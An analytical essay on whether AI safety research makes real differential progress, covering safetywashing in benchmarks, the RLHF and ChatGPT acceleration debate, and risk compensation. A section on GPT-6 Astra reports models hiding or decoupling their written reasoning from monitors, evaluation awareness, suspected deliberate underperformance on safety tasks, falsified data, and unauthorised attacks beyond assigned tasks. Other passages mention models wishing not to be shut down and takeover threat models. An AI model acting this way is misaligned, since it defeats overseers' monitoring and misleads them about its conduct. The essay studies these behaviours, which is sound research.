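Here k is the number of points a safety score usually rises when capability rises by one standard deviation. Suppose a new model scores 12 points higher than the old one on a safety benchmark and is one standard deviation more capable. If k is 12, the differential progress is 12 − 12 = 0, and the developer has only shown that its model is more capable. If k is 5, the differential progress is 7 points. On a test where safety scores usually fall by 6 points per standard deviation of capability, k is −6, so a new model that only matched the old score would have made 6 points of progress.

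The correlation uses only the order of the models, so it does not determine k. It could be 90% on a test where the best model leads the worst by 2 points, or on one where the lead is 50. Ren and colleagues therefore look at the slope as well, and consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high. Scores also vary by chance, so if equally capable models often differ by 4 points, a surplus of 2 is weak evidence of progress.

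In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika, who both later worked on the safetywashing study, proposed that safety papers report both sides of this comparison. They imagine a researcher trying to improve on model A. Model B is safer than A by the chosen measure and no more capable, while model C is both safer and more capable. They consider B the clearer improvement because C's extra capability could help or harm.

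Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers first measure how far a method advances a specific safety goal, then measure its effect on ordinary signs of ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, or scores in Atari games. A more cautious researcher would also look for methods that leave general ability nearly unchanged. As an example, Hendrycks and Mazeika plot how well image models detect anomalies, which are inputs unlike their training data. More accurate models generally detect anomalies better, but some methods do better than accuracy alone would predict.

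In the sum from the first section, r is the chance that the result would have come in time without the project. A safety gain that will arrive with the next larger model anyway has a high r. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that if a safety property improves reliably with scale, researchers may do more good by working on problems that larger models will still have.

### Limits of the correlations

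Correlations between finished models cannot show what any particular technique does, because the chat models differ in size, training data and developer. If rich companies train larger models and also spend more on safety, safety and capability scores will rise together even if neither causes the other. Ren and colleagues partly checked for this by also testing 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant and includes much of the safety work. TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 69.7% and MT-Bench at 64.2%, so ability probably explains much of the pattern.

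A technique can also damage a safety property without much effect on that property's correlation with general ability. Chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, though its correlation with accuracy was low in both groups. To find out what a technique does, researchers have to apply it to one model and measure safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring this would last, because in research on corrupted images, early safety measures controlled for general ability but later work went back to measures that did not. They would rather build the control into the benchmark, as RMS calibration error does.

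A low correlation does not make a test good, since a benchmark that gave random scores would also have one. The WMDP result arises because the benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and its safety score is higher when a model answers fewer questions correctly. The score is useful for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a capable model, but ranking all models by it would put some of the least knowledgeable ones near the top.

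The models in the safetywashing study date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies cover newer models or more benchmarks but use other methods, so they don't replicate it exactly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) covers up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and four safety benchmarks for agents (AI systems that act through tools). One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether models can tell safe behaviour from unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell the difference to some extent.

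The three benchmarks with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. R-Judge and AgentHarm, which measures compliance with harmful requests, had seemed to trade off in a sample of seven models, where their correlation was −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. This is a reason to be careful with correlations from a handful of models, and even 26 is a small sample.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* also offers some support for the earlier results. It measures general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, which began as a tool for safety experiments. After adjusting for that knowledge, the strongest link (+0.72) was between AgentHarm and a second test of harmful compliance. AgentHarm therefore seems to measure something real, but narrower than "safety".

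*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that capability benchmarks with the same label tend to rank models in a similar order. But correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label, whether refusal, safety detection or bias, vary widely and are often zero or negative. A company whose model does badly on one bias test may be able to find another on which it does well, and truthfully report the good result.

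Users may be safer even when differential progress is zero. For example, a more capable medical assistant might misread fewer doses. But the same gain in capability can make misuse more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but could also give help with weapon design that GPT-2 could not. GPT-5 would do better on a test of accidents but might do worse than GPT-2 on a test of misuse.

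A safety method may also be worth having even though it raises capability. Suppose a technique adds 20 points to a safety score, and its capability gain alone would usually add 12. The other 8 points are differential progress, and companies may adopt the technique more readily because it improves their product. Someone who thinks every lost day of preparation is harmful could still oppose it. The benchmark is some evidence of how much the method helps, but it doesn't show how much sooner dangerous capabilities will arrive.

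For the same reason, one of Ren and colleagues' conclusions seems too strong. They call alignment theory, which derives research problems from large-scale risks, counterproductive as a guide for safety research. Much of that theory concerns very capable systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. MT-Bench doesn't test for this, and they acknowledge that current alignment benchmarks would miss such failures. The high correlation is a good reason to distrust MT-Bench as a safety measure, but it is much weaker evidence about the theory.

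### GPT-6 Astra: better conduct and less visible reasoning

A developer can report large safety gains and a serious safety loss in the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased, meaning that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour. The main evidence is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests, abilities and risks.

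In one test, OpenAI gave its models office tasks in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. Without the confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user first, misaligned outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. Users get the policy by default, and with it the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%.

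| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes, without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misaligned outcomes, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misalignment flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Simulated coding tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Success at controlling its written reasoning on request (medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

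Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the improvement might come from ability. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, allows a better comparison. OpenAI found it about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol at cybersecurity and slightly worse at debugging research code, but it received 36% fewer serious flags in simulated coding work. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into a decoy system outside its assigned task in 59.6% of runs, while GPT-6 Sol never did. Since the two models are roughly equal in ability, most of this looks like differential progress. It suggests that OpenAI's alignment training works, at least on tests that the company mostly chose and ran itself.

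Monitorability fell because Astra tends to write less in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and what it does write is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI also asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In one example, Astra had to answer a history question without reasoning about it. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer, so its written reasoning showed nothing about how it reached that answer.

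In the simulated coding work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks and found 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lower count is harder to interpret because OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the chain of thought, and a model that reveals less there could receive fewer flags without behaving better. The office test is less affected because it counts outcomes such as unauthorised payments. Monitors that saw only a model's actions also did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

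A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. That helps, but it excludes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

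Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately does poorly on safety tasks it dislikes. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* questions whether some of Astra's apparently better behaviour is good news or a warning sign.

Small changes to a test can also greatly change the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. When the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Either figure could be reported as Astra's score, but neither predicts the rate among users, whose instructions vary widely.

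Total misbehaviour can fall while the misbehaviour that nobody stops rises. To use invented detection rates, monitors might stop 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes but only 40% of Astra's. At the rates without the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 188 such outcomes in 1,000 tasks, and about 19 would get through. Astra would produce only 34, but about 20 would get through. If monitors stopped 50% of Astra's, 17 would get through and Astra would be the safer model.

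The real detection rates may well be more favourable to Astra. When OpenAI instructed it to carry out sabotage secretly, a monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught almost all of the successful attempts. OpenAI had set this monitor to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. Monitors that saw only the reasoning missed more. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes did not give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert security staff immediately.

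## Safety techniques that speed up the field or would have come anyway

A safety method can work as its inventors promised and still raise the risk, if it also makes AI products sell better and draws more money into building stronger systems. In the earlier sum, this harm is a·h, the number of days by which the work brings dangerous capabilities forward multiplied by the risk added by each lost day. One unusually detailed argument about the size of this harm concerns RLHF, which safety researchers developed and OpenAI then used to make ChatGPT.

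### How RLHF works

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. The base model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. If a user types a question, it may continue with more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions.

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to each of many further requests, and people choose the ones they prefer. From these choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score R. The usual formula ties the scores to people's choices:

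chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a two-point lead. In the last step, the first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because training might otherwise produce strange answers that score well but that people would dislike.

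With this method, people only need to recognise a good answer, not define one. That is also its main weakness, because they may reward an answer that looks good but is wrong.

### Why safety researchers built it

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, explains why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI, or make it act as people intend, was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well in training and then act against people too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was more interested in elaborate methods such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they couldn't judge alone.

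Those methods all require a model to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to considered that impractical. He wanted to show that it worked and considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who eventually wanted to have AI systems debate each other, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over that team and helped refine the technique until it seemed ready for products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

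Christiano still stands behind the work. He thinks most fields advance by solving real problems one at a time, and that few people will listen to warnings about how RLHF might fail if nobody has built it. Building it also shows which of those failures occur and teaches safety researchers to turn theory into working systems. He fears that if the safety community avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful, it would have no practical experience when it needed some.

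He concedes that the timing was partly wrong. He had expected the more elaborate methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches better suited to small models. He finds this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. It reduces the work's estimated benefit even if RLHF didn't speed up the field.

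Some commenters on the essay also doubted that RLHF is safer than the alternatives. A model that only imitates people won't deliberately do things they wouldn't do, whereas a model trained to get high scores may find harmful ways of getting them. Some pointed to an Anthropic paper in which models trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down. Others replied that large models without RLHF did much the same in that paper. Christiano suspects that the difference in safety between equally useful models is small, but he says he is uncertain and that the question needs experiments. Preference tests can't settle it because they largely track general ability.

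### The argument over ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive. RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite, and Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers that politeness crucial to its initial success.

In his essay, published that same January, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue. He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities to be small, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, though not among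 the top ten. He put the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent, or "a few days". The two figures agree, since 0.2% to 0.4% of four years is about 3 to 6 days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where they were arguing, replied that he was very confused. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which he estimated was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with most of that. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

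Much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3 credits RLHF with everything OpenAI changed in between, including a stronger base model. Christiano preferred to compare two models that OpenAI offered to software developers: text-davinci-002, trained by supervised fine-tuning, partly on the answers that reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003, trained with a reward model and PPO. He thought the improvement was real but modest. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had made ChatGPT for conversation with the public and made it easy to use, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He believed that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that GPT-4 would probably have made people notice if ChatGPT hadn't.

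Other people in the discussion had used both models and disagreed about them. One, who worked with OpenAI's models most days, saw a big improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. Another found text-davinci-002 poor at dialogue and thought ChatGPT was qualitatively better on the day it came out. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. Some people also use "RLHF" for any training that rewards answers people rated highly, which would include text-davinci-002. Under that broader definition, an outsider would attribute much more of the progress to RLHF.

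In February 2023 Microsoft gave its search engine Bing a chatbot, known as Sydney, which was sometimes hostile to users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that supervised training alone gives a product no company can sell. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. Habryka agreed that poor data might be the explanation, though he was sceptical and suggested a bet. Someone else guessed that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. If so, comparing typical answers understates RLHF's value to a company that fears embarrassment.

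### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. As far as he knew, John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Schulman worked on reinforcement learning and liked to make useful things, so he would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also had safety motives, and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Habryka added that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF training, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He would have found it stronger evidence for Christiano's view if independent teams elsewhere had done the same.

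Another critic suggested that Christiano's defence implied his own contribution was neutral, since others would have done the work anyway. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and is the main effect of most science and engineering. This seems right, but it applies to the harm as well. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived six months later, its inventors are responsible only for the benefits and the acceleration that came from having it six months sooner. An outsider should be suspicious of a researcher who calls the work indispensable when discussing its benefits but inevitable when discussing its harms.

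### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano at first thought the $10 billion was far too much. He thought that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other things had each moved investment by that much, their effects would add up to far more than the real variation in AI investment. Habryka explained that he had guessed total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, with about half of it varying with circumstances and about half of that variation depending on which products took off. By these guesses, products accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8–20% of that.

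Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and said he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2–5% under that definition. He also corrected his own objection. The squares of independent effects add up, so 100 causes could each move investment by $10 billion and together produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Counterfactual effects can also overlap. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, the whole company depends on each of them.

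They ended with estimates of time:

| What to remove | Estimated delay | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| A 2–5% increase in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or under a week if it lasted a single year | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |

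Habryka's number was higher because he thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards human-level AI, and would speed it up three to five times as much as other AI investment. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

The last two rows look fairly close, but they concern ChatGPT, not RLHF. An outsider can estimate RLHF's effect by multiplying ChatGPT's effect by RLHF's share of it and by the chance that nobody would have supplied a substitute. Habryka put the share at half or more. If he also thought there was an 80% chance of no substitute, the middle of his range would give 12 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.8 weeks, or about 34 days. A sceptic who starts from the middle of Christiano's range, and puts the share at 10% and the chance of no substitute at 20%, gets 2.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.05 weeks, or about 8 hours. These shares and chances are invented,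 apart from Habryka's half, but with them a fivefold disagreement about ChatGPT becomes a nearly hundredfold disagreement about RLHF.

Even if people agreed on how many days the work had sped up AI, they could still disagree about whether it did harm. Christiano thinks that drawing the world's attention to AI a week earlier did little harm and may have been good, because so few people were working on the risks in 2018 that a week of their time achieved little. He expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. He also believes slower progress early leads to faster progress later, when people realise what they have overlooked and spending catches up. Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and he expected regulation to be harder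 once both had committed themselves to AI. Someone objected that very large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

We have more facts now, but we still can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI's safety team had worked on something else. Habryka reasonably raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing its growth, but that growth doesn't show how much of the impact came from RLHF. Christiano thinks the stronger criticism of safety researchers is that they helped train language models at all, with or without RLHF.

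### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model reaches its answers, often by examining the calculations inside it. Their work could help people detect a model that hides its intentions, but a developer who understands a model better can also improve it more easily.

The clearest evidence of such spillover in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) concerns induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. When a word reappears in a text, they make the model more likely to predict the word that followed it before. Two papers on capabilities cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. Mckernon and Shovelain also mention DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which worked out how model size should grow with computing power and so led to a better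 model. That example is weaker, because researchers can find such a rule by comparing training runs, without looking inside any model.

A citation shows where an idea came from, but not how many days the idea saved or whether the researchers would have had it anyway. Future capability gains are the more serious worry. Nate Soares, quoted by Mckernon and Shovelain, warns that if interpretability succeeds well enough to matter for safety, it will probably produce serious capability gains first. Mckernon and Shovelain are especially concerned that AI that interprets itself could use what it learns to improve itself. Researchers had already used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in the much older GPT-2.

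Commercial researchers probably far outnumber safety researchers, which limits how much safety research can speed up the field. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, the capabilities workforce would grow by 10%, and progress would speed up by less than that if each additional person contributes less than the last. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing and this halved their progress, the field would lose half its safety research to avoid a probably much smaller acceleration. These averages can mislead, however, because a few results may account for most of the acceleration.

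Mckernon and Shovelain don't recommend abandoning interpretability. They think it safer to study a model's values than its plans, and safer to explain models to people than to other models. They consider some work, such as Neel Nanda's analysis of how one network does modular arithmetic, too specialised to help capabilities much. They suggest sharing riskier findings only with selected people. They point out that if companies will deploy very powerful AI whatever happens, people will need to understand it, and the side effects on capabilities will matter less.

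### Safety work that companies would pay for

Companies have their own reasons to make models safe. If a model leaks customers' data, the company loses sales and risks lawsuits. In a simple economic model, a company adds to its safety budget until another dollar spent on safety would bring in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Suppose it stops at $100 million, and a charity then gives it safety research that would have cost it $10 million. The company can cut its safety budget to $90 million without reducing the total amount of safety work, and spend the other $10 million elsewhere, perhaps on capabilities.

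This assumes that the charity's work and the company's are interchangeable, which they may not be. A company may be content once embarrassing failures stop, while researchers who fear a catastrophe would also want to know whether the model has merely learned to hide them. Christiano similarly argues that RLHF is cleaner and more flexible than the fixes companies might otherwise have used. There is also plenty of work that companies have little reason to fund, such as developing ways to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty. A charity that pays for this work probably isn't replacing another funder.

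By the same reasoning, the more obviously companies profit from a technique, the less credit or blame its inventors deserve. A funder can ask whether a company would have produced the result within a few months anyway. The answer may change quickly. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. An incident like that gives companies much stronger commercial reasons to work on containing their agents.

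### Safer systems and bolder developers

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Similarly, RLHF may make a company comfortable releasing a more capable model than it otherwise would.

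A formal model shows how far this could go. Let C be how far a company pushes capabilities, measured by the benefit to itself, and let S be the amount of safety work. A catastrophe has a value of zero to the company, and life without the new AI has a value of k. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is P = e^(−C/S), then:

expected value to the company = e^(−C/S) × (k + C)

A small increase in C raises the second factor by the proportion 1/(k + C) for each unit and lowers the first by 1/S. The company stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k, or doesn't build the system at all if S is below k. With k = 1, the results are:

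| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen if C cannot exceed 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

If the company kept C at 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78%. Instead the company raises C to 3, and the chance falls to 47%. This is rational by the company's own standards, because safety work has reduced the risk from each unit of capability, and the expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89. When k is zero, meaning the company considers life without the AI no better than catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37% however much safety work anyone does.

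These percentages come from a convenient formula and are not estimates of the real danger, but the model does show when compensation is likely to be strong. In the last two columns, the company has nothing to gain from going beyond C = 3, so further safety work eventually reduces the risk. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, however, airlines had little to gain from recklessness, and better safety saved lives. Racing drivers, by contrast, can gain a lot from a little more speed, and studies of the American racing series NASCAR have found especially strong compensation.

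Many studies of other activities have found that people take little or no extra risk when safety improves. Some may have ended too soon, since drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer, but people don't always cancel out safety improvements. In AI, the effect of safety work depends largely on whether safety worries are holding companies back. If a company already builds and releases everything it can, it has no room to take more risk, so safety work reduces the danger. But a company holding back a powerful model because it seems too dangerous might release it after a modest safety improvement.

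Exaggerated safety claims increase the risk further. If S is 2 but the company believes it is 4, the company chooses C = 3, as in the table, and the real chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−3/2), or 22%, instead of the 47% it expects. Research that shows how little a safety method achieves could therefore reduce risk even if it doesn't make any model safer.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum essay, argues that when safety measures are voluntary, cautious laboratories adopt them and slow down while reckless ones don't. The reckless laboratories then attract more investment, use their better models to build still better ones, and take the lead. Strong safety research is part of both the essay's worst scenario, where regulation is weak, and its best, where regulation is strong.

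This argument applies mainly to measures that take time or money. RLHF made products better, so even a reckless company had a reason to use it. The essay also acknowledges that safety research might improve every laboratory a little, that customers might prefer safer suppliers, and that a careless company might lose more time to accidents than a careful one loses to testing. If any of these effects is large, the argument fails. If they are all small, a funder who pays for an expensive safety measure might do well to also fund a campaign to make it compulsory.

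### Failures as warnings

Visible failures alarm the public and governments, which then push companies to take more care. As failures become rarer, this pressure fades, and safety effort may fall with it. If so, a charity that pays to remove visible failures may achieve little in the long run, because it also removes the pressure that would have made companies or governments act.

Some people who hope for an international treaty on AI would rather have more warnings while AI is still too weak to take over. They divide the future into three periods. In the first, AI could not take control even without special safeguards, so a failure might do serious damage but people could recover. In the second, only safeguards prevent a takeover. In the third, safeguards are no longer enough, and the outcome depends on the goals the AI has acquired. On this view, safeguards that hide problems may do harm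 in the first period, although they become essential in the second. Researchers might therefore develop control methods now and keep companies from using them until later.

This plan is dangerous because nobody knows when the first period ends, and a company that waits for one more useful accident may already be in the second. The accidents also hurt people, and a company that could have prevented one would be taking a serious risk with other people's safety for an uncertain political effect.

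Christiano doubts that the political effect would happen. He compares avoiding RLHF to fighting a sensible tax reform in the hope that a more painful system will turn voters against new taxes. This might keep taxes down, but it would probably make them do more harm overall. He also thinks it "unreasonably optimistic" to expect that superficial problems will force companies to find deep solutions. Without RLHF, they would try many cruder fixes, and if a problem became serious enough, they would develop RLHF after all. In the meantime, people would underestimate what AI could do.

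A major disaster doesn't always lead to good policy either. Some people who want more warnings suspect that countries would be better prepared for pandemics if well-funded groups had had plans ready before Covid-19. So they recommend funding political advocacy, so that someone can explain an incident to politicians and propose a response. Such advocacy is useful whether or not anyone welcomes the incident.

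Researchers can also produce warnings on purpose, under controlled conditions. Christiano would like to see experiments in which a weak AI system behaves well for a long time and then overpowers a weak overseer. He believes most machine learning researchers would find this extremely convincing evidence about stronger systems, and that RLHF makes such experiments easier. If he is right, people can fix failures in products and still show the public what might go wrong, although some of these experiments are risky.

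### Alignment as the wrong goal

Nielsen objects to much alignment work even if it succeeds. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever or whatever uses it, whether or not it escapes human control. A superintelligence might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. A well-aligned commercial model would refuse to help, but armies, intelligence agencies and criminals could use the same techniques to build models that follow different rules. They could also remove a model's safeguards. Nielsen cites an experiment by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues in which a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

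Nielsen argues that alignment work speeds up the danger from AI, and gives RLHF as an example. He says it kept ChatGPT acceptable to customers, governments and the media, and that the product's success helped start a race to superintelligence. He expects each new generation of alignment methods to do the same for a more powerful generation of models. He compares the researchers to a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics by strengthening only their arms, which helps at first but eventually makes them a worse swimmer. Nielsen believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

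He thinks no one should build superintelligence without aligning it, but his claim is about what one more person or dollar can add. Companies already pay for alignment because it makes their products work, so he advises people to do safety work that the market won't pay for, such as improving institutions, developing defences against dangerous technologies, or pushing for a pause. He suggests asking whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society.

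Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, replied that a single superintelligence might come to dominate the world, in which case everything would depend on its aims and alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and that plenty of people would already be working on it. He thinks alignment work has so far brought superintelligence closer, while probably making it less likely that there will be only one.

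Other readers objected that an aligned superintelligence could decline to develop dangerous technologies and help protect people from those that others develop, while weaker defences would only delay the danger. Some also think that a worldwide pause is unlikely. If so, a shift away from alignment might make the outcome of the race more dangerous without slowing it. Nielsen doesn't fully answer this in his reply to Byrnes, because he assumes that companies will supply enough alignment work of the right kind.

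Companies have a strong reason to stop a model from insulting customers, and a weaker one to look for failures that customers wouldn't notice until it was too late. Christiano himself rejects the idea that every improvement to RLHF counts as progress on alignment. He wants more work on failures that are too rare to show up in training, on answers that people can't check, and on models that seem to have information they don't give their users. He expects even this research to make AI more useful, so the objection that safety work speeds up the field would still apply. But companies could put off much of this research for years without losing customers.

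## How biology has tried to sort dangerous research from useful research

Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. Some virus experiments might help prevent a pandemic or might start one. Since 2011, scientists and officials have used expert boards, risk calculations and a series of US government policies to work out which experiments are worth doing. The best-known dispute concerns gain-of-function research on bird flu. The people who judged that research had advantages that people judging AI research usually lack, including records of past laboratory accidents and, in one case, full access to the unpublished results.

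### The bird flu experiments

In the early 2000s, the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The virologists Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, their laboratories were looking for genetic markers of this ability, which health officials could watch for in wild viruses. In 2011 both groups submitted papers describing altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans.

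Supporters expected the results to give earlier warning of a pandemic and help officials choose strains for vaccines. Critics feared that the virus might escape, or that someone might use the papers to make a weapon. *A Plea for Caution*, a critical essay, compares the two cases as chains of probabilities. It argues that the benefit was limited and depended on an unlikely event, while the harm could be enormous and an escape would become more likely as more laboratories worked with the virus. Even with a vaccine ready, it warns, a first wave could kill millions of people. The essay recommends restricting such work to a few laboratories with the highest level of security.

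The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, and on 30 December 2011, before either paper came out, three of the agency's leaders defended it in the Washington Post under the title "A flu risk worth taking". Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of such experiments, argues in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that no virologist could speak freely after that. He may be exaggerating, since several scientists did object, but a researcher who depended on NIH grants had an obvious reason to keep quiet.

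### An expert board that changed its mind

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, read both manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. Its members considered the main finding important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt in this way. But they thought the details would allow others to make the virus, so they recommended publishing the papers without those details. Early in 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. The pause lasted more than eight months.

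In February the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting, and both teams then revised their papers. The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. This time, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

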